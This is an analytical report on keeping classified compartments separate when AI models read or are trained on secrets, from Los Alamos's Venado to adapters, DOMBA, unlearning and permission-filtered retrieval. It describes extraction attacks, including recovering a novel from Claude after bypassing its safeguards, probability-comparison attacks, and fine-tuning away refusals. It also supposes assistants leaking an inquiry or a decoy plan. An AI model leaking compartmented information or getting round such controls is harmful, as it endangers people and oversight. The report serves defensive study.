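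The government defines special access programs by their access rules rather than their subject. Under Executive Order 13526, only a few senior officials may create one. Unless a law requires the program, they must find both that the information is exceptionally vulnerable or threatened and that the normal access rules are not enough to protect it. Intelligence agencies have an equivalent, called controlled access programs, under a directive that Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates to October 2015. Programs vary in how much damage a leak would do and how much an AI system needs the information. A reasonable starting point is one enclave for each program, because a single shared enclave would reunite information that officials had deliberately separated. If the government doesn't acknowledge a program, even its name in a list of folders or user groups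 could be a leak.

The U.S. government sometimes learns of a flaw in widely used software that the manufacturer doesn't know about. It can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or attack. Agencies make that choice together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a White House charter published in 2017. Separate classification rules determine who may know about the flaw in the meantime.

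The damage from leaking such a flaw can be only partly repaired. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that experts widely attribute to the National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry attack used one of the tools to spread through computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Covert access to a foreign network is more fragile, since the network's owner can close it or use it to supply false information. AI systems that help military hackers may need both kinds of secret, but other systems can work without them. For example, an assistant that maintains government computers can follow an instruction to switch off a feature without being told the reason.

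Counterintelligence inquiries need special separation because the person under investigation may use the AI system. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, repeatedly searched the bureau's case database for his own name and address to see whether colleagues suspected him. An AI assistant with access to the inquiry files could tip off a suspect without quoting the files, perhaps by suddenly refusing routine requests.

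Public directives cover counterintelligence programs in general, but none appears to specify which AI systems may process the files from a counterintelligence inquiry. Those files should be in an enclave that neither the suspect nor the shared assistant's ordinary administrators can enter. Investigators may need copies of the assistant's logs and should be able to get them without an administrator noticing the request. The shared assistant needs no substitute for the files because none of its tasks involve the inquiry.

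In military deception, too, many participants must not know the purpose of what they are doing. A commander might send trucks north to make the enemy expect an attack there. If an assistant that writes the drivers' orders knows the real plan, it might try to be helpful by explaining that the journey is a decoy. US joint doctrine lists security among the principles of military deception and calls for limiting knowledge of the plan. The planners' enclave can hold the full plan, while the assistant that writes movement orders needs only a destination and a time. The plan becomes much less sensitive once the operation ends, unless the planners hope to use the same trick again.

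### Information for one task at a time

Negotiating limits lose most of their value when the talks end. Suppose a government will pay up to $100 million a year for a foreign base, and the host country would accept $60 million. Both sides would gain from any price in between. If the host learns the upper limit, it can hold out for almost $100 million, which could cost the other government nearly $40 million a year. The public classification rules cover foreign relations but don't require a special compartment for such limits. The delegation's assistant can reasonably have the figure while it compares offers. When it drafts text for the other side, it should work without the figure and submit the result to a service that answers only yes or no.

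No one may pass on originator-controlled information without the consent of the body that produced it. The intelligence agencies' guidance on this control, ICPG 710.1, dates from July 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list. Information from foreign governments has similar protection. Executive Order 13526 presumes that disclosing such information without authorization damages national security, partly because a partner whose secrets leak may stop sharing them. For both kinds of information, the potential damage and the system's need vary widely, so the decision to withhold has to depend on consent. A partner who allows an analyst to consult a report with an AI system has not necessarily agreed to let anyone train a model on it. If the partner later withdraws permission, an operator can delete the report from a document store but not from a model's weights.

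Raw data on citizens needs to be restricted even when its release would not harm national security, because the main risk is to the people concerned. US intelligence agencies have to follow procedures approved by the attorney general and, for some surveillance, by a court. They also have a well-established substitute for raw data, the masked report, which replaces a name with a phrase such as "U.S. Person 1". A reader can ask for the name if the work requires it. ODNI's *ICPG 107.1* covers requests for the nonpublic identity of a "U.S. person", a term that includes citizens and permanent residents. An AI system can start with the same masked report and receive the name for a single task after an official approves the request. Training the system on the raw data could expose that data to later users who had made no such request.

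### Official and unofficial rankings

The table summarizes how the four criteria apply. The categories are based on official laws and directives, but the ratings and levels of access are this report's own judgments, based on the reasoning above. An agency with classified knowledge of the risks might reach different conclusions.

| Information | Damage from a leak | Repair | AI system's need | Substitute | Level of access |
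|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of human sources | Deaths | None | Low | Pseudonym | Never |
| Cryptographic keys | Severe | New keys, but old messages stay exposed | None | Signing or decrypting device | Never |
| Nuclear launch codes | Extreme | New codes, if anyone notices the leak | None | None necessary | Never |
| Nuclear weapons design | Extreme | None | High in weapons research | Partial data | Enclave |
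| Nuclear war plans | Extreme | Slow | High for planners | Quantities and dates | Enclave |
| Submarine positions | Extreme | The boat can move, but its habits remain known | High for patrol planners | Ranges | Enclave |
| Special access programs | Varies, often severe | Usually slow | High within the program | Approved summary | One enclave per program |
| Undisclosed flaws and covert access | Severe | Partial | High for cyber teams | Instructions without reasons | Enclave |
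| Counterintelligence inquiries | Severe | Little | High for investigators only | None necessary elsewhere | Enclave closed to the suspect |
| Deception plans | Severe until the operation ends | A new plan, if there is time | High for planners | Orders without the purpose | Enclave |
| Negotiating limits | Moderate to severe | Little during the talks | High for the delegation | Yes-or-no service | Per task |
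| Originator-controlled and partner information | Varies | Trust returns slowly | Varies | Tearline | Per task, with consent |
| Raw data on citizens | Harm to individuals | Little | Varies | Pseudonym | Per task, with legal authority |

The rules on how long secrets last are the closest thing to an official ranking. Executive Order 13526 normally requires officials who classify information to set a date or event for its declassification, but it makes exceptions for information that would clearly reveal a human source and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. These are two of the categories in which a leak is hardest to repair. The table also accounts for how much an AI system needs the information, which the order does not address, so it places source names and weapon designs at different levels.

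A second official rule lets agencies hide the fact that a secret exists. Intelligence Community Directive 501, issued in 2009, gives agencies a "responsibility to provide", meaning they should make information available to colleagues whose mission needs it. According to the Congressional Research Service, authorized personnel must be able to use automated searches to discover everything an agency collects or produces, unless the director of national intelligence decides otherwise. Discovery means learning that information exists and doesn't include a right to read it.

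The procedure for exceptions is in separate guidance, ICPG 501.1, *Exemption of Information from Discovery*. The head of an agency recommends an exemption, and the director decides. According to the 2009 guidance on disputes, each agency also has a review board of senior officials who normally keep their access to exempt information and can look for material that their colleagues need but can't search for. The director may restrict the board members' access too, but the director's staff must review those restrictions every year. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance*, still included ICPG 501.1 in mid-2026, with a notice that intelligence policies were under review.

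There is no public list of the information the director has exempted. An AI assistant could reveal that an exempt file exists by showing its title in search results or by reporting that the user lacks permission to open it. Exempt files therefore need to be kept out of any index that a shared assistant searches, as well as locked. The office that owns the files might still use them with an AI system in its own enclave, because exempting files from discovery does not prohibit using AI on them.

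### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Potential damage alone is not enough to settle which information to withhold from an AI system. If it were, nuclear weapons laboratories would be among the last places to install a commercial AI model, but Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, has done so. The laboratory first announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on Venado, then its newest supercomputer, and said the machine would move to a classified network.

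By August 2025 the move was complete and Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Los Alamos researchers share the machine with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. The announced work includes studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* describes the work as research for the nuclear weapons stockpile.

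The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so its scientists judge the condition of old warheads from simulations, laboratory experiments and past test results. A model without classified information could explain the general chemistry of plutonium, but might not be able to interpret measurements from a particular warhead. In this case b is large, and there may be no adequate substitute.

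The laboratories have also kept this work apart from everyday AI use. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) reported that its staff had been using a general chatbot, SandiaAI Chat, since May 2024 for sensitive but unclassified questions. Venado's models run on a government machine on a classified network. This arrangement is close to the enclave level in the table, and it counts strongly against a blanket ban on letting nuclear weapons information reach an AI model.

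The models don't necessarily have complete weapon designs. The public announcements describe running o3, not training it on weapons data, and they don't specify which documents researchers may give it. Plutonium aging is also a narrower subject than how to build a warhead. There is no public assessment of whether the arrangement has prevented leaks. Officials judged the benefit worth the risk, but outsiders can't check their judgment.

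The use of AI in nuclear weapons work continues to grow. In April 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reported on the Los Alamos installation. No public source appears to name a newer model on Venado than o3, which is now well behind OpenAI's current models. In June the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the warheads, announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle. Its engineers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight testing faster and at lower cost (NNSA, 2026). In July the agency presented plans for two more Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which will run both simulations and AI agents. It expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026).

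A larger change may come from the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program to combine the national laboratories' computers, data and AI. Scientific American reports that the program will use AI to search the Energy Department's archive, including results from classified experiments and weapons tests. A researcher studying one warhead part needs a limited set of measurements, but an AI system that searches the whole archive could combine facts that the archive's owners had kept apart. The result might need classification by compilation.

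Venado still needs compartments, even inside an enclave. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, while Sandia is responsible for most of the other components, including devices that prevent unauthorized use. A plutonium researcher at Los Alamos doesn't automatically need to know how those devices could fail. Because the three laboratories share Venado, their security officers have to control which files the model can use for each person.

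## What happens when secrets are trained into a model?

Per-person controls on Venado's files can work only while the files stay outside the model's weights. The Pentagon has nevertheless considered training models on classified data. A model can get facts by looking up documents, but training can also teach it a field's vocabulary, habits and style.

### How a fact enters the weights

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During training, software gives the model a passage, checks the probability it assigned to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. If the passage reads "Boat 7 sails on Monday", the adjustment makes "Monday" a little more likely after "Boat 7 sails on". The fact exists only as a change in the probabilities that the weights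 produce, not as an entry in a table.

In simplified form, the final weights are

w = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights, each g is the adjustment computed from one batch of text, and η sets the size of the steps. The software keeps only the total. Someone who has the total can't recover the separate adjustments, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 12 doesn't reveal what they were.

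Training on a patrol schedule and training on an order for potatoes also change many of the same weights. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rejects any attempt to wall off part of a finished model because the model's knowledge is spread across the network and entangled with its general abilities.

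A model's weights carry no label showing which fact came from which compartment. Under the highest-label principle, they take the highest classification level and every compartment in the training data. If the navy trained its fictional supply assistant on supply orders, sonar fault reports and patrol schedules, the weights would become (Top Secret, {PATROL, SONAR}). The clerks who order food could no longer use the assistant. If the navy let them continue, it would be relying on the model itself to withhold the patrol schedules from them.

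### How people recover memorized text

A model can't store its whole training set word for word. Morris and colleagues estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights could therefore hold about 3.6 billion bytes, the length of about 1.2 million reports of 3,000 characters each. This is an upper limit, and a model trained on far more text than it can hold keeps most of it only as general patterns. But the documents in a single compartment could easily fit within the limit.

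The simplest way to recover a memorized passage is to give the model the opening words and let it continue. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues did this with commercial models in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They got only 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

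Researchers have known for years that models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, and that larger models and longer prompts also make memorization more likely. Unlike a famous novel, a patrol schedule wouldn't have many copies online, but an agency that fine-tunes a model on a small archive usually trains on it several times, and the same code names and places recur across reports.

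An attacker can sometimes learn a secret without getting the model to write it out. If the system reveals its probabilities, the attacker can test guesses by comparing those probabilities with the ones from a similar model that never trained on the data. For example, if the navy's model gives "Boat 7 sails on Monday" 50 times the probability that the comparison model does, and no other day shows such a gap, the attacker has learned the day of departure.

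The best-known mathematical defense against such attacks is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. It suits hospital data, where each patient appears in only a few records, but a compartment's secrets may appear in thousands of documents. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) cites earlier work in which using differential privacy to protect a whole body of documents on one subject made the model perform too poorly to be useful.

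### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks could read such data to answer a question but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Earlier agreements to train models had covered only older image-recognition systems and commercially available data.

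The training would take place in a data center accredited for classified work, using a copy of a company's model and the government's data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials first wanted to test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. All of this came from one unnamed defense official, so it describes an intention at that time rather than a settled program.

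These safeguards do more to keep secrets from leaving the government than to keep them separate within it. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the information would be unlikely to reach the public. But if the whole department used one model, he said, people without the right clearance could get answers based on secrets they weren't allowed to see.

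### What the military-tuned models learned from

By September 2026 the Pentagon was using models that Vincent described as "military-tuned". No public document shows what data the companies used to tune them or confirms that anyone has trained a large language model on classified data under the March plan.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies could receive briefings on military operations and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", and the Pentagon hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". Developers normally use benchmarks to test models, but they can also train on them. Later versions of the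 contracts added products, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

Tuning a model for the military also doesn't have to involve secrets. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document called for a special OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the clause. A developer could lower refusal rates by training a model on invented examples of military requests, without any classified text.

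The public promises about training data mainly concern unclassified work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, keeps data within its own environment and that the data won't be used for training. OpenAI promises only that data from GenAI.mil doesn't train its "public or commercial models". That wording would allow OpenAI to train a separate government-only model on this data, but it isn't evidence that such a model exists.

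Smaller companies may be the first to train models on classified data. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes new firms that adapt open models for classified settings and offer "secure fine-tuning". An agency that has its own copy of an open model can fine-tune it on its own machines without asking the original developer.

### One model for each set of compartments

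The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each set of compartments a user might hold. A person admitted to PATROL and SONAR would use a model trained on those two compartments and material open to everyone. The model couldn't repeat material from a third compartment, because it wouldn't have been trained on any.

The number of possible sets doubles with each added compartment, so ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, and twenty allow more than a million. An agency needs models only for the sets its users hold, so one with 200 users would need at most 200 models. Corrections could still require a lot of retraining. If the agency had all 1,024 models, each compartment's documents would be in 512 of them, and it would have to retrain all 512 if a foreign partner withdrew one report.

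Training a model on narrow data also makes it weaker. Segal and colleagues compared models that each trained on one access level with a single model that trained on everything. Lacking an organization's restricted files, they used recipes from ten classes of dish and reviews of 50 films, treating each class or film as an access level. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better. The separate models scored 27.9 on recipes and 54.2 on reviews, against 15.6 and 41.6 for the single model. A modern model might lose less because it starts with much more general knowledge than the small 2018 model in this test.

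### Adapters and experts

An agency can avoid training most of the 1,024 models by training a small part for each compartment and combining the parts as needed. Each part is usually an adapter, a set of extra weights that works alongside a base model and is often about 1% of its size. Engineers freeze the base model, train one adapter on PATROL documents and another on SONAR documents, and store them as separate files. When a planner asks a question, the software loads only the adapters that the planner is allowed to use.

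*AdapterSwap* (2024) set out this arrangement for access control and data deletion. If someone withdraws a document, engineers retrain only one adapter. *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), by researchers at Oracle, compares three ways of serving people with different permissions. The system can load one adapter for one body of data, merge several adapters into one, or use an adapter trained on a combination of data. Training for each combination preserves links between subjects but brings back the problem of 1,024 sets. Merging needs only ten adapters, but their adjustments can interfere with one another and make answers worse.

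The Oracle researchers also proposed a measure of whether the separation works, called access advantage. It compares a model's performance on a body of data with and without user permission. A large gap means that the adapter improves performance and that the improvement disappears when the software leaves the adapter out. The researchers tested the measure on public news stories and exam-style questions. A base model may already know some of this material, so a small gap could mean a useless adapter rather than a leak.

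Some documents belong to more than one compartment, a difficulty that doesn't appear in tidy test data. A report that a sonar fault kept a submarine in port, for example, belongs to both PATROL and SONAR, so it can't go into either adapter. The navy needs a third adapter for people admitted to both, or has to leave the report out of training. The number of adapters therefore depends on how many combinations of labels appear on the documents, which could be far more than ten. Zhang and colleagues likewise object that adapters take a lot of resources to train and are poorly suited to changing permissions.

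*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses larger parts. Its model is a mixture of experts, with several blocks of weights and a router that selects which blocks to use for each token. Each owner of private data trains an expert on its own machines alongside a frozen copy of a public model, so the owners never pool their data. Because every expert was trained to work with the same public model, engineers can combine the experts afterward without further training on the private data. They can also remove an expert along with its entry in the router.

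The institute tested models with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the experts raised the average score by 41% over the public model alone. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, performance on news fell while the other abilities hardly changed. They also tried to extract training text from a model that included the mathematics expert, and recovered under 1% of the documents they sampled. This suggests little word-for-word copying, but the test didn't measure whether the expert would answer questions about facts in the documents. When a user isn't authorized to see an expert's training data, it is safer for the software to leave that expert out altogether.

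FlexOlmo was designed to let data owners withdraw their data, not to check users' clearances, but an agency could adapt it by choosing the experts for each request according to the user's compartments. This would make the model much bigger, since every compartment adds several billion weights.

### DOMBA's two models

Segal and colleagues first circulated DOMBA in 2024. The method runs two models side by side and generates only text that is plausible under both.

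First, engineers divide the access levels into two groups that share no secrets and train one model on each. Suppose PATROL goes to model A and SONAR to model B. Next, they prepare a version for each access level. For sonar engineers, they give model A extra training on SONAR documents, so that both models have learned about sonar but only A has learned about patrols. When a sonar engineer asks a question, the software takes roughly the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible token, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

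The choice of the smaller value matters. Suppose a sonar engineer asks which of 1,000 ports a submarine will visit. Model A, which trained on the schedule, gives the right port 97% and each of the others 0.003%. Model B gives every port 0.1%. Averaging the two would leave the right port at about 49%, and the secret would be out. If the models rate all other words alike, the smaller values are 0.1% for the right port and 0.003% for each of the other 999. After rescaling, the right port has a probability of

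0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 999 × 0.003) ≈ 3.2%.

The protection is much weaker when there are few possible answers. Suppose the question is which of four days the boat sails. Model A gives Monday 97% and the other days 1% each, while model B gives each day 25%. Taking the smaller value for each day lowers Monday to 25% but also leaves the other days at 1% each, so after rescaling, Monday still gets 25 ÷ 28, or about 89%.

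This doesn't contradict the theorem behind DOMBA. Segal and colleagues define a token's exposure as how much its probability rises from one model to another, relative to a typical token. They prove an upper limit on the combined model's exposure over either of the two models, and show that no other way of combining them could achieve a lower one. The theorem limits how far the secret word can rise relative to the whole vocabulary, but not how far its few rivals can fall.

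The tests with recipes and film reviews used distinctive ingredients and the names of cast members as stand-ins for secrets. An attacker tried to tell these from decoys by comparing probabilities. A score of 0.5 means the attacker did no better than guessing, and 1 means the attacker was always right.

| Measure | DOMBA | One model per access level | One unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, recipes | 16.9 | 27.9 | 15.6 |
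| Perplexity, film reviews | 42.5 | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| Attack score, recipes | 0.54 | Secrets not in the model | 0.81 |
| Attack score, film reviews | 0.62 | Secrets not in the model | 0.83 |

DOMBA lost little usefulness, with perplexity 2 to 8% above the unprotected model's. The attack still did better than guessing. In another test, the researchers planted a random seven-word phrase 30 times in the data for each access level. In the unprotected model trained on film reviews, only about one in 270 million phrases of that length was more likely than the planted one. With DOMBA, about one in five was more likely, which makes the planted phrase impractical to extract.

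The method requires running two models, and the researchers didn't test it for users with several access rights. It also depends on dividing the secrets cleanly. If fault reports in SONAR mention when boats sail, both models may learn the schedule, and taking the smaller probability no longer hides it. Segal and colleagues expect that most organizations can divide their secrets this way because their documents cover varied subjects. That is less likely to hold for military compartments, which often cover different aspects of the same operation.

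### Keys and steering

The remaining methods leave the secrets in weights that everyone uses and try to control when the model reveals them. *SudoLM* (2024) does this with a key, a string of text that authorized users include in their prompts. Developers train the model on pairs of examples, rewarding a full answer when a restricted question comes with the key and a refusal when it doesn't. *SudoLM* reports that, in experiments that included restricting medical knowledge, the key controlled access and the model kept its general usefulness.

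The key resembles a password but offers less protection. A file encrypted with a password is unreadable without it, whereas a SudoLM model contains the restricted knowledge in usable form whether or not anyone supplies the key. The model has only learned to respond differently when the key is present. A user who finds another prompt with the same effect, or fine-tunes a copy of the model to stop refusing, doesn't need the key. One key also unlocks all the restricted knowledge, so ten compartments would need ten keys and a model trained to tell them apart.

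Newer methods intervene while the model processes text. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. In Activation-Space Anchored Access Control (AAAC), Zhang and colleagues first run sample questions for each category of user through the model and average the activations from certain middle layers to get an anchor for that category. When a real question arrives, the software measures how far the question's activations are from the user's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, the software refuses the request. In between, it shifts the activations toward the user's anchor and away from the anchors of categories the user doesn't belong to.

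Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on 11,000 questions for five company departments, using three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. With AAAC, restricted terms appeared at a rate of 0.5 to 0.9%, compared with 1.8 to 3.3% when the prompt only stated the access rules. This measure counts particular words, so it could miss a paraphrased secret. The share of answers that met an authorized user's request was about the same or slightly higher for two of the models, but fell from 81% to 75% for Gemma. Responses took 10 to 25% longer than with no access rules.

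Attackers who pretended to belong to another department succeeded in 8–10% of attempts, compared with 28–31% with written rules. That is a large improvement but not enough for a compartment, because seven independent attempts at a 10% success rate would have about a 52% chance of at least one success. The researchers also left the models' weights unchanged and never trained the models on the departments' files, so the experiment measured whether a model stayed within a department's subject matter, which is easier than hiding facts it has memorized.

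PERMIT, a related method from the same research group, learns which adjustments to make instead of using fixed anchors. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared activations for the same question under different permissions. In one model with 3,584 activations per layer, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the difference. The method trains a small set of extra weights to adjust the activations along a few such directions, with different settings for each permission.

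The test of PERMIT used about 16,000 documents from a fictional-style hospital administration dataset, with four roles and four permission levels for each. The share of answers that disclosed restricted information fell to between 0 and 2.5%, and a combined score for accuracy and completeness was more than 18% higher than the best earlier method's. But the documents were mostly in the model's context, and it is safer to remove restricted fields from such documents before giving them to the model. PERMIT would be more valuable for secrets in the weights, which can't be removed this way, but the test provides little evidence about how well it protects them.

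### Filtering before training and unlearning afterward

An agency can also decide that some secrets shouldn't be in a model's weights, regardless of who uses it. It can remove the documents before training, or train on everything and then try to remove the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

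Researchers filtered out documents on a dangerous subject, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. The filtering added less than 1% to the total computation, and they found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

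Filtered models could still use the missing information when someone put it in their context. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues counted this as a weakness, because a malicious user could supply the information. For need-to-know it is an advantage, because a model that never trained on patrol schedules can still work with one that an authorized planner gives it.

*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) refined the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, and tested it on medicine. For the largest model, the filtering was equivalent to cutting the computing power used to learn medicine by a factor of about 7,000. An agency could keep a long report for training and remove only the paragraphs from a restricted compartment. Paragraphs in classified documents normally carry classification markings, which give the filter better guidance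 than it would get from a biology article. The filter would still miss a secret that someone had copied into an unmarked file.

Unlearning is attractive because it doesn't require training a new model. The usual methods adjust a trained model's weights until it answers badly on the chosen subject. Two results from 2024 cast doubt on whether this removes the knowledge. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned supposedly unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that couldn't be deduced from them. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Another team found that unlearned models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and that storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, raised this to 83%.

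Deeb and Roger's experiment is the more worrying one for compartments. An attacker who wants a secret schedule can't train the model on it, but one who has a few old schedules, perhaps because they were declassified, might recover the rest by training the model on those. This wouldn't work if the schedules had never been in the original training data.

More recent work has made removal more durable. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a partly randomized copy of the model to imitate the unlearned one, so that less of the hidden knowledge carries over. During training, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) lets text on a chosen subject change only a reserved portion of the weights, which the developers later set to zero. When biology was removed this way from a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring it took seven times as many fine-tuning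 steps as with a standard unlearning method. Reserved weights come close to giving a model the labels it normally lacks, but some knowledge can still end up in the shared weights, especially from text that nobody labeled correctly.

### Guarantees and tendencies

A method can guarantee that a user won't extract a document they may not read only if the weights used to answer that user were never changed by the document. No prompt can then make the model recite it from memory. The guarantee doesn't extend to the facts in the document, since the same facts may appear in a permitted file or follow from several permitted files. It also doesn't cover documents that reach the model through its context.

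| Method | Protection | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving documents out of training | Guarantee | Correct labels |
| One model per access set | Guarantee | Correct labels, and the right model for each user |
| Separate adapters or experts | Guarantee | Correct labels, the right parts for each user, and a base model free of secrets |
| DOMBA | Mathematical limit on exposure | Two groups with no shared secrets, and many plausible answers |
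| Reserved weights set to zero | Tendency | How little knowledge spills into the other weights |
| Unlearning | Tendency | Nobody fine-tuning or compressing the model afterward |
| SudoLM's key | Tendency | A secret key, and a model that refuses reliably without it |
| AAAC and PERMIT | Tendency | New questions and attacks resembling the tested ones |

Adapters' advantage over the other methods grows if the model is stolen. A thief can run a steered model without the steering, fine-tune away a SudoLM model's refusals, or remove DOMBA's limit by running one of its two models alone. Adapters are separate files, so an agency can encrypt each one and store it in its own compartment's enclave. A thief who takes the base model and the SONAR adapter still has nothing from PATROL.

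The March plan could therefore lead to very different systems. If a single model were trained on all the department's secrets, keeping compartments separate would depend on the model's tendency to withhold information. A shared model trained on unclassified data, with an adapter for each compartment that needs one, could guarantee that separation.

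## Can lookup and permissions keep compartments apart?

An agency doesn't have to train separate models or adapters if it leaves its secrets in documents and has software look them up for each question. This can keep compartments apart if a program outside the model removes every document the user isn't allowed to read before the model receives any text. The protection depends on the labels on the documents and the software that checks them. Both have failed in real systems since 2025, and researchers have shown how an outsider can exploit an assistant's legitimate access.

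### One question from start to finish

German follows the Iraq analyst from Raymond's example through a system of this kind. The analyst is preparing a report on US Navy forces in the Persian Gulf and asks for the latest count of warships there. To see what happens to the labels, suppose that the analyst has a Top Secret clearance and admission to SI (intercepted communications) but not to TK (satellites). Suppose also that three reports answer the question: a Secret port report, a TOP SECRET//SI intercept and a TOP SECRET//TK satellite report. The system then works as follows:

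1. The analyst logs in, and the system gets the analyst's current clearance and compartments from an official directory. Nothing the analyst types can change them.
2. The software compares the analyst's label with each document's label and rules out the satellite report.
3. It searches the remaining documents for passages close in meaning to the question and copies the best matches into the model's context.
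4. A commercial model such as Gemini, running on secure servers, writes an answer from those passages.
5. The software labels the answer TOP SECRET//SI, the lowest label that dominates those of both reports.
6. When the session ends, the system deletes the question, the passages and the answer. If it keeps a log entry, the entry has the same label as the answer.

In German's version, the analyst has a separate library of documents about Iraq. This is safer than filtering a shared library, because a faulty filter could return documents that the separate library wouldn't contain. An agency could keep one library for each label that appears on its documents and search all the libraries a user may open. The system can combine search results from different libraries because they don't interfere with one another as merged adapters can.

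Thousands of government teams already use products that search restricted documents. In April 2026, German reported that 14,000 teams in 27 US agencies subscribed to Ask Sage, a platform that lets people question commercial models about their own restricted data. GenAI.mil couldn't yet search external databases of classified files.

### Why the filter has to act before the model

An operator could instead give the model all three reports and tell it to withhold the satellite one, or have a second program check the answer. Either way, the satellite report would be in the context and could leak through the reasoning trace, the log or a hidden instruction. The highest-label principle would also make the answer TOP SECRET//SI/TK, which the analyst is not allowed to read.

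A program that checks the finished answer can easily miss a secret. Suppose the port report and the intercept both give a count of eleven warships, while the satellite report gives twelve. If the model answers "twelve", it reveals the satellite finding in one word, with no marking or code name for the program to detect.

The order of searching and filtering matters too. Some systems search the whole library, take the ten best matches, and then drop the ones the user may not read. The model never receives a forbidden document, but the user may get nothing useful. If the user may read 5% of the library, and permitted documents are no more or less relevant than the others, the chance that none of the ten matches is permitted is

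0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or about 60%.

If a system picks the ten best matches and then removes those the user isn't permitted to see, it may miss permitted reports that answer the question but rank just below the top ten. An empty result can also suggest to the user that hidden documents exist. It is better to filter by permission first and take the ten best matches from what remains.

### Leaks that get past the filter

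A filter that works perfectly will still release a document whose label or permissions are wrong. This problem is common in businesses that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read its user's work e-mail, chats and files. Microsoft says Copilot only shows users data they already have permission to view. But *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites open to the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when a company adopts Copilot.

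Labeling mistakes mattered less when people had to search by hand. Suppose 100 of an agency's 100,000 documents have labels that are too low. They might go unread for years, because few people would open them by chance. A search by meaning can find one as soon as somebody asks about its subject. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that permission systems had relied on effort to deter curious employees, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired." He said the company had seen many cases in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had it.

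The retrieval system can also mislabel text. Before anyone can search a library, software has to convert the files and cut them into passages, and each passage needs the label of its source. Unstructured, Raymond's company, converts files for this purpose, including some in unusual classified formats. Permissions also change. If the index stores a copy of each person's access rights and refreshes it every Friday, someone who loses access to a compartment on Monday can still search it until Friday. The system should therefore check the official directory for every question.

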